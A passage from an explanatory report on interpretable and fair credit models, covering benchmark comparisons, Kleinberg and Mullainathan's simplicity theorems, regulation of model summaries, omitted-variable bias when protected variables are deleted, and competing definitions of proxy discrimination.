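| Tuned linear model | 949 | 793 | 31% | 24% |

The ratings work as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten times in eleven. They imply that the linear model would beat the boosted trees on about 22 per cent of the data sets where the outcome is a category, such as default or repayment, and 10 per cent of those where it is a number. The last two columns compare each method with whichever did best on each data set. If the best method had an AUC of 0.90 and error meant 1 − AUC, error differences of 21 and 31 per cent would put the boosted trees at about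 0.87 and the linear model at about 0.855.

*TabArena* (2025), a related benchmark with 51 data sets, found a similar gap. The best method's error was about 31 per cent lower than that of a tuned linear model, but only 8 per cent lower than that of the best boosted trees. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports newer results for the same benchmark, in which pretrained models came first and linear models were far behind boosted trees.

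These results count against any general claim that readable models match complex ones. But linear models are the only readable models among BeyondArena's 41 entries, which include no scorecards, optimal trees or additive models with curves. The linear models' results also varied a lot, so a linear model can be a good choice for one data set and a poor one for another. For predicting categories, they ranked ahead of random forests, which average many decision trees, on a measure that rewards occasional high placings.

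*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods with each other on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas were best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a data set did not reliably indicate which method would be. A lender predicting default would therefore have to try several methods. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

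Some researchers are trying to make pretrained models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. Other models base each prediction on similar past cases. A lender using one of these could show which earlier borrowers counted most in a decision, but would still have to derive reason codes from them.

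Average accuracy also doesn't show who gains from a complex model and who is harmed by its mistakes. Rudin points out that a company can sell a secret model, whereas anyone can copy a short rule list. The company may not be accountable for the model's individual errors, which harm the people it is used to judge.

### Simplification as grouping

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) examines how simplifying a model affects a disadvantaged group. In the paper's set-up, a lender, employer or college ranks applicants and accepts a fixed share of them. Each applicant has a list of features, x, and belongs to either an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. An applicant's true merit, f(x), depends only on these features, so two people with the same features have equal merit whichever group they belong to.

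Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge the result by two measures. *Efficiency* is the average merit of the people accepted, and *equity* is the share of them who come from group D.

A simplified version of f divides applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features and leaves the others open, and the rule gives everyone in a cell that cell's average merit. One cell might contain everyone with a steady job and no missed payments, regardless of savings. Dropping a variable creates cells like this, and so does a decision tree, where each leaf is a cell. A rule counts as a simplification only if it puts some people with different merit in the same cell.

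They define disadvantage with a condition on the two groups' shares. If f(x) > f(x′), then

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D),

where μ(x, A) is the proportion of all applicants who have features x and belong to group A. In other words, the ratio of A applicants to D applicants rises at every step up in merit.

### The two theorems

The first theorem is that for every simple rule, some other rule is at least as efficient and as equitable at every acceptance rate, and better on both measures at one or more of those rates.

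To prove this, Kleinberg and Mullainathan move a few people out of a cell. Suppose a cell contains both groups with the same range of features. Its strongest D applicants are better than the cell's average, so moving some of them ahead of the cell raises both measures. In other cells, moving some of the weakest A applicants down has the same effect. If the number moved is small enough, the rest of the cell keeps its place in the ranking.

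The hardest case is a rule in which any cell containing both groups contains only people of equal merit. The disadvantage condition then guarantees that some A applicant scores higher than a D applicant with identical features. Moving a few such people to the rank they deserve also improves both measures in this case.

The second theorem covers simplified rules that ignore group membership. Splitting the cells of any such rule by group raises efficiency and lowers equity. The disadvantage condition also holds within each cell, so in a cell of mixed merit, the A applicants have higher merit on average than the D applicants. After the split, the A applicants move up in the ranking and the D applicants move down. With the full function f, using group membership would not make the ranking more accurate.

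### A worked case

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group D apply, and all have the same first feature. Merit is 1 for people who have a second feature and 0.5 for people who don't. Sixty A applicants and 30 D applicants have the second feature. A rule that drops this feature gives everyone the overall average merit, (90 × 1 + 110 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.725. But average merit is 0.80 in group A and 0.65 in group D, so without the second feature, group membership helps predict merit even though merit depends only on the features.

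Let there be 90 places, with a lottery to settle ties.

| What the ranking uses | Average merit of people accepted | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1.00 | 33% |
| First feature only | 0.725 | 50% |
| First feature and group | 0.80 | 0% |
| First feature only, but D applicants with the second feature go first | 0.78 | 61% |

Adding group membership to the simple rule raises average merit and excludes group D completely, as the second theorem predicts. The last rule beats the simple one on both measures, as the first theorem predicts.

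The simplification harms the applicants who have the second feature. Ranking on both features accepts all 30 D applicants who have it, while the lottery accepts only 13 or 14 of them on average. Once the decision-maker uses group membership, none of the 30 is accepted, while about 36 of the 40 A applicants without the feature are.

However, the lottery accepts 45 D applicants overall, compared with 30 under the accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same pattern at some acceptance rates in one of their examples. Their theorem means that some other rule is better than the simple one on both measures, but the simple rule can still be better for group D than the most accurate rule.

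Group membership can even be more useful than any single feature. Suppose merit is 1 for anyone with at least two of three features and 0 for everyone else, and that each feature is present in 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group D. A decision-maker who must accept half the applicants using only one variable would get an average merit of 0.91 by accepting those with a particular feature and 0.97 by accepting group A.

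Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in Agan and Starr's field experiment on hiring. After some places barred employers from asking about criminal records, racial gaps in callback rates grew. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race.

### How far the theorems apply

The better rule in the first theorem may use group membership, which American credit law would forbid for race or sex. In the worked case, no rule that ignores the group can beat the lottery on both merit and equity. Giving a place to someone with the second feature instead of someone without it raises average merit. But a third of the people with the feature are from group D, compared with 64 per cent of those without it, so equity falls. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that group D could be people from a poor area or poorly funded schools, which selectors may often take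 into account. They also think legislators should know what is lost when they prohibit a factor.

The second theorem still matters when the law bans using group membership, because other variables can carry similar information. For example, if a lender drops savings from its model, an applicant's neighbourhood may become useful because it indicates savings.

The disadvantage condition requires more than a difference in averages. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, average merit is 0.182 in group A and 0.174 in group D. But D applicants have higher average merit both among people with the first feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). Group A is ahead overall only because more of its members have the first feature, a reversal known as *Simpson's paradox*. If a decision-maker drops the second feature in this example, adding group membership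 helps group D.

The theorems also assume that true merit is known, but a lender has to estimate it from limited data. A simple model may give better estimates when there are few past cases. The theorems also do not establish how large the improvement would be.

A linear model can be readable without being simple in this sense, because it adds up weighted features instead of giving everyone in a cell the same average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models. An additive model that keeps all the useful variables may avoid much of the problem. The theorems are mainly a reason for caution about trees with few leaves and models with few variables.

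### A regulator who sees only a summary

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares two ways to regulate lenders. The regulator can limit them to simple models, or let them use complex models and regulate a summary of each one. In the paper's theory, the lender wants the most accurate predictions, and the regulator also cares about something else, such as the gap between racial groups.

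The summary is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. The regulator decides what the coefficients in this regression must be. The lender then chooses the most accurate model that has the required summary, so its final score is

the part set by the regulator + the lender's preferred remainder.

In one example, a company lets a manager build a model that screens job applicants using their college degrees and employment gaps. If the summary of the model covers only degrees, the company controls how much a degree counts, but the manager can use employment gaps freely. If women have more gaps, the model may still favour men. A summary that covers employment gaps would be more useful to the company, even if degrees explain more of the scores.

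Requiring a simple model gives the regulator full control but loses any pattern that the simple form cannot express. Blattner and colleagues prove that regulating the summary is better for the regulator when

error in summarising the disagreement < error in simplifying the regulator's ideal model.

The disagreement is the difference between the lender's ideal score and the regulator's for each applicant. Both errors are average squared errors.

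For a regulator concerned about group gaps, the ideal score is

f(x) − λ × [g(x) − ḡ] / [2ḡ(1 − ḡ)],

where f(x) is the probability of repayment, g(x) is the probability that someone with file x belongs to the majority, ḡ is the majority's overall share, and λ measures how much the regulator dislikes the gap. With ḡ at 0.8 and λ at 0.08, the formula subtracts a quarter of the difference between g(x) and 0.8. An applicant whose file suggests a 60 per cent chance of belonging to the majority gains five percentage points, and one at 90 per cent loses 2.5. The disagreement therefore depends only on how strongly each file indicates group membership, so the most useful summary uses the variables that best predict membership.

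### The credit test

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the models on 80 per cent of the files and tested them on the rest. The lender's model used boosted trees with 518 variables to predict default within two years. The simple alternative was a linear regression with five variables. No model used race or ethnicity as an input, but the researchers estimated each person's group from names and addresses to measure the gaps between groups. They counted an applicant as approved if the predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 per cent.

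The general summary used the five variables that best predicted repayment, such as the share of accounts that had ever been overdue. The summary aimed at disparities used the five that best predicted minority status, such as the average credit card limit.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
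| Complex, constraint on general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, constraint on summary aimed at disparities | Near 0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The paper's introduction reports that the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but its results table shows that a gap of 1.0 point remained when the regulator chose the simple model, and 1.8 points when the lender did. The simple models therefore narrowed the original gap by about 3.5 and 2.7 points, much more than the introduction suggests, but they lost more accuracy than the constrained complex models.

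The near-zero gap also depends on the 85 per cent cut-off. Average scores still differed by 4.0 points under the constraint aimed at disparities, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. If a lender also used the scores to set interest rates, minority borrowers could pay more.

Most of the simple model's lost accuracy came from limiting it to five variables. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934. A logistic regression on the same variables had an AUC of 0.863, against 0.867 for the trees. This fits Rudin's claim that complex forms often add little, although a formula with 518 variables would be hard to review. A single commercial credit score, used alone, also predicted default better than the five-variable models.

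The test is therefore a weak comparison with the best readable models. Blattner and colleagues report similar results with ten and twenty variables but did not try an optimised scorecard or an additive model with curved terms.

In a second test, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down would all default in a recession. Constraining the summary reduced the recession error from 0.178 to about 0.156 with either choice of variables, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. The choice of summary mattered less here because both versions mostly used signs of past credit trouble.

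### When simple models are the better choice

The theory favours simple models when the regulator's ideal model is already close to simple, so the restriction loses little. Rudin expects this to be common. The theory also favours them when the lender and regulator disagree strongly in ways that a short summary would miss. For instance, a regulator might care a great deal about racial gaps while hundreds of weak clues together reveal race. Controlling five of those clues could leave much of the gap in place.

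A simple model can also create a disagreement between a regulator and a lender. Suppose both want accurate predictions, but the regulator cares more than the lender about borrowers in small towns. A complex model that is accurate for everyone suits both. A simple model has to trade accuracy for some borrowers against accuracy for others, and the best trade-off depends on which borrowers are given more weight.

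Regulating a summary demands a lot of the regulator, which must work out its own ideal model to set the coefficients. In the theory, it can do this because it knows how features relate to repayment. The theory also assumes that the lender cares only about accuracy, but a lender that wanted to exclude a group could try to do so in the part of the model that the summary leaves out.

The approach may also be hard to use in American lending now. It raises the scores of applicants who appear from their files to belong to a minority, and the amended Regulation B may treat this deliberate use of permitted variables to favour a group as unlawful.

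*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) describes the choice between restricting models and inspecting them as one of timing. A rule that allows only readable models applies before the lender has seen what the data contain. A regulator can instead inspect the trained model before the lender uses it, which is rarely possible with a loan officer's judgment. Inspection avoids a blanket restriction and can still prevent harm, but the regulator may need access to the training data and enough expertise to evaluate a complicated model.

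Even a successful inspection would not give refused applicants their reasons, because a summary of how a model treats hundreds of thousands of people doesn't explain any single refusal. A lender that keeps its complex model would still have to rely on post-hoc explanations for its denial notices, and applicants would be harmed when those explanations are wrong.

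## What happens when the prohibited variable is simply deleted?

A lender barred from using race or sex can delete the variable and train a blind model on the rest of its data. Changing only an applicant's recorded race or sex then cannot change the score. But the algorithm still fits the remaining variables to the same outcomes, so if one of them is more common in one group, its weight can absorb part of the deleted variable's effect. This is called *omitted-variable bias*.

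### How a weight absorbs the missing variable

Suppose an outcome y depends on a permitted variable x and a prohibited variable d:

y = a + bx + cd.

Without d, the lender can fit only a constant and a weight on x. To find that weight, predict d from x with a straight line, d = g + sx + u. The slope s equals Cov(x, d) / Var(x), and u is the part of d that is uncorrelated with x. Substituting this into the first formula gives

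y = (a + cg) + (b + cs)x + cu.

Ordinary regression treats the last term as noise because it is uncorrelated with x, so the weight on x is b + cs instead of b. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, derives the same result and notes that collecting more data does not remove the bias.

Suppose a lender's applicants come from two groups of equal size, A and B. Twenty per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B have a short credit history (x = 1). The recorded default rate is 5 per cent, plus 5 percentage points for a short history and 10 percentage points for belonging to group B.

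Group B makes up 80 per cent of people with a short history and 20 per cent of people with a long one. Regressing group membership on short history therefore gives a slope of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When the lender deletes the group variable, the weight on a short history rises from 5 points to 5 + 10 × 0.6 = 11.

| Applicant | Share of own group | Full model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, long history | 80% | 5% | 7% |
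| A, short history | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| B, long history | 20% | 15% | 7% |
| B, short history | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| Average of A | | 6% | 9.2% |
| Average of B | | 19% | 15.8% |

The gap between the group averages falls from 13 points to 6.6. Of the remaining 6.6 points, 3 come from the difference in credit histories, weighted at the original 5 points each. The other 3.6 are part of the group effect, which now enters the score through the larger weight on credit history.

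The blind model's predictions are correct on average given the information it has, since 18 per cent of all applicants with a short history do default. But it gives the same score to people with very different recorded risks. Deleting the variable raises the predicted risk for an A member with a short history from 10 per cent to 18 per cent, and lowers it for a B member with a long history from 15 per cent to 7 per cent.

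The effect on decisions depends on the cut-off. At the one-sixth cut-off from the German credit example, the full model refuses 80 per cent of B and nobody in A. The blind model refuses the same people in B and also 20 per cent of A, which narrows the gap in refusals without approving anyone else in B. At a cut-off of 12 per cent, the full model would refuse everyone in B, and the blind model would approve the 20 per cent of B with long histories.

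Deletion can also make a model rank people from the same group in the wrong order of risk. Suppose a missed payment adds 8 percentage points to an applicant's risk and is equally common among all four kinds of applicant. Its weight stays at 8 when the lender deletes the group variable. In group A, someone with a short history and no missed payment has a risk of 10 per cent, and someone with a long history and a missed payment has a risk of 13 per cent. The blind model estimates their risks at 18 and 15 per cent, so it ranks the safer applicant as riskier.

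If the lender refuses the safer applicant, the notice will list "length of credit history". This accurately describes the blind model, but 6 of the 11 points for a short history come from the group effect.

The formula b + cs applies to ordinary regression. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) warns that under other methods, weights can change for other reasons. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, may give two identical variables a weight of 0.5 each, but give one a weight of 1 if the other is missing. Lasso, which pushes some weights to zero, may unpredictably drop either one. A rise in a variable's weight after deletion therefore doesn't prove that the variable was standing in for the group.

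### Where the group effect comes from

The 10 points for group B might reflect prejudice in the records. Žliobaitė imagines a society where monthly pay is 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. In a sample of ten people, immigrants average 4 years of education and natives 6.6. A salary model trained without immigrant status learns the formula 602 + 128 × years of education. It recommends 730 for someone with one year of education, although in the data an immigrant with that much education earned 600 and a native earned 1,100.

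Žliobaitė concludes that deleting the prohibited variable is likely to amplify discrimination, but whether it does depends on the comparison. The average gap is 760 in actual pay and 333 in the recommendations of the model trained without the variable. It would be 260 if everyone received the same base pay plus 100 for each year of education, which is the true value of a year. The model therefore reduces the original discrimination but still favours natives more than that pay scale would.

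Omitted-variable bias can also arise when the records are fair. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers a hiring model with no data on public service, which is relevant to the job and more common among female applicants. Other features that differ by gender partly stand in for public service. Similarly, members of group B might default more often because they have less savings, which the lender does not record. The paper notes that biased records and missing variables often cause problems that look the same in practice. A lender that sees the weight on credit history rise to 11 cannot tell from this alone whether the model is reproducing prejudice or picking up a real difference in savings.

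### Many weak clues

With many variables, a blind model can recover much more of the group effect. If the outcome is still a + bx + cd, the best prediction without d is

a + bx + c × P(B | x),

where x now stands for all the permitted inputs and P(B | x) is the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to group B. In the credit example, this probability averages 0.68 among B members and 0.32 among A members. The difference is 0.36, so 3.6 of the 10 points return. If the inputs revealed the group perfectly, all 10 would.

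*Redundant encoding* means that the deleted variable can be reconstructed from other data. Suppose each of 100 yes-or-no clues applies to 60 per cent of group B and 40 per cent of group A, and the clues are independent within each group. Guessing a person's group from one clue is right 60 per cent of the time, while going by the majority of all 100 is right about 98 per cent of the time. A model that combines the clues well would recover more than nine of the 10 points. Real clues overlap, so a lender would need more of them for the same accuracy.

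*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) argues that deleting the fields for a person's sex and the sex they are interested in from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay. An informal study found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends could be used to predict his own. The paper adds that when other data reveal a prohibited variable in this way, they can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about the connection.

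An ordinary scorecard can add up individual clues to a person's group, but a flexible model can also use combinations of clues. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups, A and B, rent their homes and half own cars. In A, all the renters and none of the homeowners own cars, while in B the reverse is true. Neither housing nor car ownership alone helps predict a person's group, but together they identify it with certainty. A decision tree can use this pattern by splitting on housing and then on car ownership, although a greedy algorithm might not find those splits. A scorecard that only adds points for each fact cannot use the pattern.

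The training algorithm selects patterns that reduce prediction errors. If group membership helps predict the recorded outcome, so will any combination of the remaining inputs that closely tracks membership. The algorithm can therefore use such a combination without being set up to identify the group.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested how blind models absorb prejudice added to the data. In the Adult census data set, they relabelled some high-earning women as low earners and trained a logistic regression to predict income without using gender. They then tested it on people with their original labels. With no relabelling, the model correctly identified high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. The gap grew to 21 points when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women, and to 55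 points when they relabelled all of them.

The other variables in the Adult data set could predict gender with an AUC of 0.93. In a second data set, about employment, the other variables could predict ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.68, and relabelling every employed member of the disadvantaged group increased the gap only from 5 points to 9. The false labels also did less damage in Adult when Ceccon and colleagues removed the variables most closely correlated with gender.

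### When deletion works

Deletion leaves the other weights unchanged in two cases. In the first, the deleted variable is unrelated to the remaining inputs, so s is zero. If half of each group had a short credit history, the blind model would predict 10 per cent for a long history and 15 per cent for a short one. The weight on history would stay at 5, and the gap between the groups' average scores would disappear. For a flexible model, combinations of the inputs must also carry no information about the group, a condition the housing and car example would not meet.

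In the second case, the deleted variable has no effect once the other inputs are accounted for, so c is zero. The algorithm then has no effect to recover, even if the other inputs reveal the group. But the groups may still have different scores. Without the 10 points for group B, both the full and the blind model would show a 3-point gap because more people in B have short histories. Deletion does not change this gap, and whether the gap is acceptable is a separate question.

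Žliobaitė expects neither condition to hold in most realistic settings. She recommends training with the prohibited variable and then replacing its contribution with a constant.

### The case against blindness

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that blinding a model to race is misleading and may do harm. Their main result is that a preference for fairness should change only how people use a prediction, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups, and not how they estimate it. A college that wants to admit more students from a disadvantaged group still needs to know which applicants from that group are most likely to do well.

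*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) illustrates how deleting a prohibited variable can hurt a disadvantaged group. Suppose a company wants to predict sales, and managers give men meaningful ratings but always give women the lowest rating. A model trained without gender uses the ratings for everyone because they help predict sales, so it underestimates the women. A model that includes gender can learn to use the ratings only for men.

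In another example, white and black residents of a city commit crimes at the same rate. The police arrest everyone who commits a crime, but half of all arrests of black residents are false. Two arrests therefore mean, on average, two crimes for a white resident and one for a black resident. A model that predicts missed court dates without race as an input has to give every arrest the same weight, so it generally overestimates the risk for black residents.

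In the credit example, recorded default was higher in group B than among A members with the same credit history, so using group membership raised B's scores and blindness lowered them. In these two examples, the disadvantaged group instead does better than others with the same inputs. Women sell more than men with the same low ratings, and black residents miss fewer court dates than white residents with the same number of arrests. Blindness therefore helps a group whose recorded outcomes are worse than those of other people with the same inputs, and harms a group whose recorded outcomes are better.

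In real data, the direction can vary from person to person. Kleinberg and colleagues report that including race can improve both equity and efficiency in college admissions. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes a test of this with data on 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended four-year colleges in the United States. The models predicted whether each student's college grade average would be below 2.75. The researchers then simulated admissions in which 14 per cent of the admitted students had averages below this level.

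| Model | Share of admitted students who were black |
|---|---|
| Blind to race | 7% |
| Inputs adjusted to have the same averages for both groups | 11% |
| Race included | 19% |

The model without race did worse than the model with race because test scores and other school results predicted college grades differently for black and white students. It placed some black students in the riskiest fifth of applicants, while the model with race correctly placed those same students in the safest tenth.

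But these results depend on how the college uses the predictions. The researchers ranked black and white students separately and chose a cut-off for each group. A college that had to use one cut-off for everyone might not see the same benefit. Only 469 of the students were black, so the size of the difference is also uncertain. An American lender could not copy the method, because Regulation B forbids using race in either the score or the cut-off.

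### The case for blindness

Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that deleting the prohibited variable often makes outcomes more equal with almost no loss of accuracy. They measure equality by the gap between two groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group that a model classifies favourably.

Logistic regression usually gives a group a single coefficient, which shifts the log odds by the same amount for everyone in the group. The effect on the probability is largest near 50 per cent. A shift of 0.75, for example, raises a probability of 90 per cent to 95 per cent, but raises a probability of 50 per cent to 68 per cent. A coefficient that fits the average difference between groups can therefore have a large effect on people near a 50 per cent cut-off.

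Höltgen and Oliver illustrate the effect of deleting sex from a model that uses New York census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. A logistic regression on education and sex classifies men as high earners if they have at least an associate's degree, which usually takes two years, but women only if they have at least a master's. It selects 47.7 per cent of men and 21.2 per cent of women. A regression on education alone uses the same cut-off for everyone and selects 38.9 per cent of men and 44.9 per cent of women. Accuracy falls only from 70.0 to 69.9 per cent.

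The single coefficient explains only part of the original gap. Boosted trees, which can treat the sexes differently at each level of education, still selected 38.9 per cent of men and 21.2 per cent of women when given data on sex.

The more general argument is that changing decisions about borderline people costs little accuracy. Selecting someone with a 48 per cent chance of being a high earner is right 48 per cent of the time, and rejecting them is right 52 per cent of the time. Höltgen and Oliver use this to limit how much near-equally accurate models can differ. If everyone's true probability is at least k away from one half, a model whose accuracy is ε below the best possible can disagree with the best model about at most

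ε / 2k

of all people. With ε at 1 percentage point and k at 5, this is 10 per cent. If the two groups are the same size, the gap in selection rates can then change by no more than 20 points. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that deletion will narrow the gap.

One set of experiments compared logistic regression and boosted-tree models with and without a protected variable (sex, race or citizenship), using two large American census data sets and the records of 69,372 Swiss jobseekers. Deleting the variable never reduced accuracy by more than 1 per cent and sometimes improved it, and it shrank the gap in selection rates between groups by about 15 to 80 per cent. Deleting sex produced the largest reductions. Deleting race from the census data reduced the gap by around 20 per cent.

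Other tests had less encouraging results. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) found that deleting gender from the Adult dataset left both accuracy and the disparity between men and women almost unchanged. This is probably because the other variables in the dataset predict gender well. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested deletion in four policy settings. Deletion reduced disparities somewhat in school crowdfunding and student outcomes, although it made the student model moderately less precise. It had no effect in housing safety, and deleting race made models for inmates' mental health slightly less fair on average.

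Höltgen and Oliver's findings are compatible with those on college admissions, because the two studies use the predictions differently. With a single cut-off, a model that includes sex may reject more women who are near it. With separate cut-offs, a decision-maker can choose how many women to select and use the more detailed model to decide which ones. The case against blindness is therefore strongest where the law allows separate cut-offs, and Höltgen and Oliver's defence of blindness matters most where everyone must meet the same one.

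One example of a single cut-off is a system for allocating job training that Austria's employment service had developed but not put into use. It would offer the costly programmes only to jobseekers at medium risk of long-term unemployment. The published version of the model lowered women's scores and lowered them further for care obligations, which it counted only for women. It put 5 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men in the high-risk group, which would not receive training. Defenders said the scores reflected real chances in the labour market.

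Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built a similar system with the Swiss records. It put people in the high-risk group if they had less than a 25 per cent chance of being employed for at least six of the next 24 months.

| Model | Men in high-risk group | Women in high-risk group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
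| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

Deleting gender from the boosted trees gave more women access to training and slightly fewer men, with almost no change in how well the model ranked people. But neither version predicts who would benefit from the training, so the results do not show which would allocate it better. Höltgen and Oliver do not recommend deletion in every case, and mention health care as a field where using a protected factor may do more good than harm. They suggest that developers test models with and without the factor, and use it only with a clear justification.

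## What makes a variable a proxy, and how can its use be detected?

A lender that deletes race from its data still has to decide which of the remaining variables are proxies for race. Scholars disagree about what makes a variable a proxy, and a test that suits one definition can give the wrong answer under another.

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) compares several definitions using a case called unintentional redlining. Redlining was the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often black ones. In Hellman's case, a bank trains an algorithm to predict repayment without giving it anyone's race. The algorithm uses applicants' postcodes, and the bank ends up refusing a disproportionate number of black and Latino applicants.

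| Basis of the definition | Postcode is a proxy for race if… | Is it a proxy in this case? |
|---|---|---|
| Association | it correlates with race | Yes |
| Borrowed predictive power | it predicts repayment only because it correlates with race | No, it also reflects wealth and income |
| Association and influence | a step in the model both tracks race and affects decisions | Depends on how the model groups postcodes |
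| Intention | someone chose it in order to select by race | No |
| History | past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Plausibly |
| Social meaning | using it expresses much the same as using race | Plausibly, but a close case |

### Correlation and borrowed predictive power

Correlation alone is a very broad definition of a proxy. Credit scores differ between racial groups, for example, but lenders generally regard them as acceptable, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. A lender that dropped every variable correlated with race would have few left to use.

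Under the Federal Reserve's narrower definition, a variable is a proxy only if its association with the outcome arises entirely through the prohibited factor. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a similar test. In their example, a life insurer may not use genetic information, but its algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy, since it predicts claims only because it correlates with having the disease genes.

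Suppose that group B makes up 80 per cent of residents in a city's northern postcodes and 20 per cent in its southern ones. If 15 per cent of group B and 5 per cent of group A default wherever they live, the default rate is 13 per cent in the north and 7 per cent in the south. Postcode does not predict default within either group, so it is a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition.

Now suppose living in the north also adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk, perhaps because northern residents have less wealth. The difference between north and south rises to 11 points, and 5 of them remain after controlling for group. Postcode is no longer a proxy under this definition, although more than half of its apparent effect still comes from group membership.

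Hellman objects that the definition therefore misses unintentional redlining. Sharma objects that whether a variable is a proxy depends on what the lender is predicting. The same postcode variable could be a proxy in a model that predicts default but not in one that predicts which customers will accept an offer.

### Tracing a proxy through a model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as a step in a model's calculation whose result is closely associated with the prohibited factor and influences the final decision.

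Suppose a town has four equally large postcodes. Everyone in W1 and W2 is white, and everyone in B1 and B2 is black. A bank that lends only in W1 and W2 is using postcode as a proxy for race. A bank that lends only in W1 and B1, perhaps because they are suburbs, is not using it as a proxy for race, even though it could have inferred everyone's race from the same data.

A bank could also hide its use of a proxy for race. Suppose half the people in each postcode have shown interest in a loan. The bank makes offers to the interested people in W1 and W2 and to the uninterested people in B1 and B2, who will probably decline. Both groups get offers at the same rate, so comparing offer rates would not reveal the proxy. But the bank's program still sorts people by whether they live in a white postcode, and this step affects who gets an offer.

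To measure association, Datta and colleagues use

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z),

where X is the result of the step, Z is the prohibited factor and H is uncertainty in bits. The condition "lives in W1 or W2" scores 1, because it reveals a person's race and race reveals whether the condition holds. "Lives in W1 or B1" scores 0. The full postcode scores 0.5, because it reveals race but race still leaves two possible postcodes. Datta and colleagues require association in both directions because a large enough set of inputs will predict almost any group. A one-way measure would therefore condemn most learned models.

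Influence is the probability that the decision would change if the step's result were replaced with that of another person chosen at random. It is one half for both the open and the hidden version of the bank's rule. The detection software reports the steps in a program that exceed chosen thresholds for association and influence. A person then has to judge whether each use is acceptable. American law, for instance, does not treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, even where the two are highly correlated.

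The result depends on how the program is written. The harmless suburban rule could also be written as "lend if exactly one of these is true: (a) the applicant lives in W1 or W2; (b) the applicant lives in W2 or B1". This version makes the same decisions, but it contains a step that reveals race and influences the outcome, so the software would report it. Datta and colleagues accept this dependence because they proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties they consider natural. One is that proxy use should still count as proxy use when an input is replaced with a formula that perfectly predicts it.

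### Intention, history and social meaning

Under American constitutional law, courts consider why someone chose a variable. In *Feeney* (1979), Massachusetts had given veterans, almost 98 per cent of whom were men, a lifetime preference for state jobs. The Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. The amended Regulation B takes a similar approach to proxies in lending.

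An algorithm has no reasons of its own, so under this definition a learned model would almost never use a proxy unless a person told it to. Hellman adds that it is unclear whether intention alone is enough to make a variable a proxy. For example, American lawyers disagree about whether a college may favour applicants whose parents did not attend college in order to admit more black and Latino students.

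Johnson (2024), in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, asks what it means for an algorithm with only neutral features to use them as proxies. According to Hellman, Johnson answers that past discrimination against a group must explain why a feature picks out the people it does. The feature doesn't have to correlate with group membership today. Postcode plausibly qualifies because past discrimination helped determine where people live. The Facebook group for people with a genetic disease probably doesn't, since they would seek each other's support even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

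Johnson treats moral unease about a case as a sign that the feature has a significant connection to the protected group. Hellman replies that this unease may instead come from a sense that the law should treat the feature like the prohibited factor.

Hellman thinks that people use the word "proxy" in all these senses, and that usage gives no way to choose between them. The important question in discrimination law is whether a decision based on the variable should require the same justification as one based on the factor itself. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some characteristics and not others.

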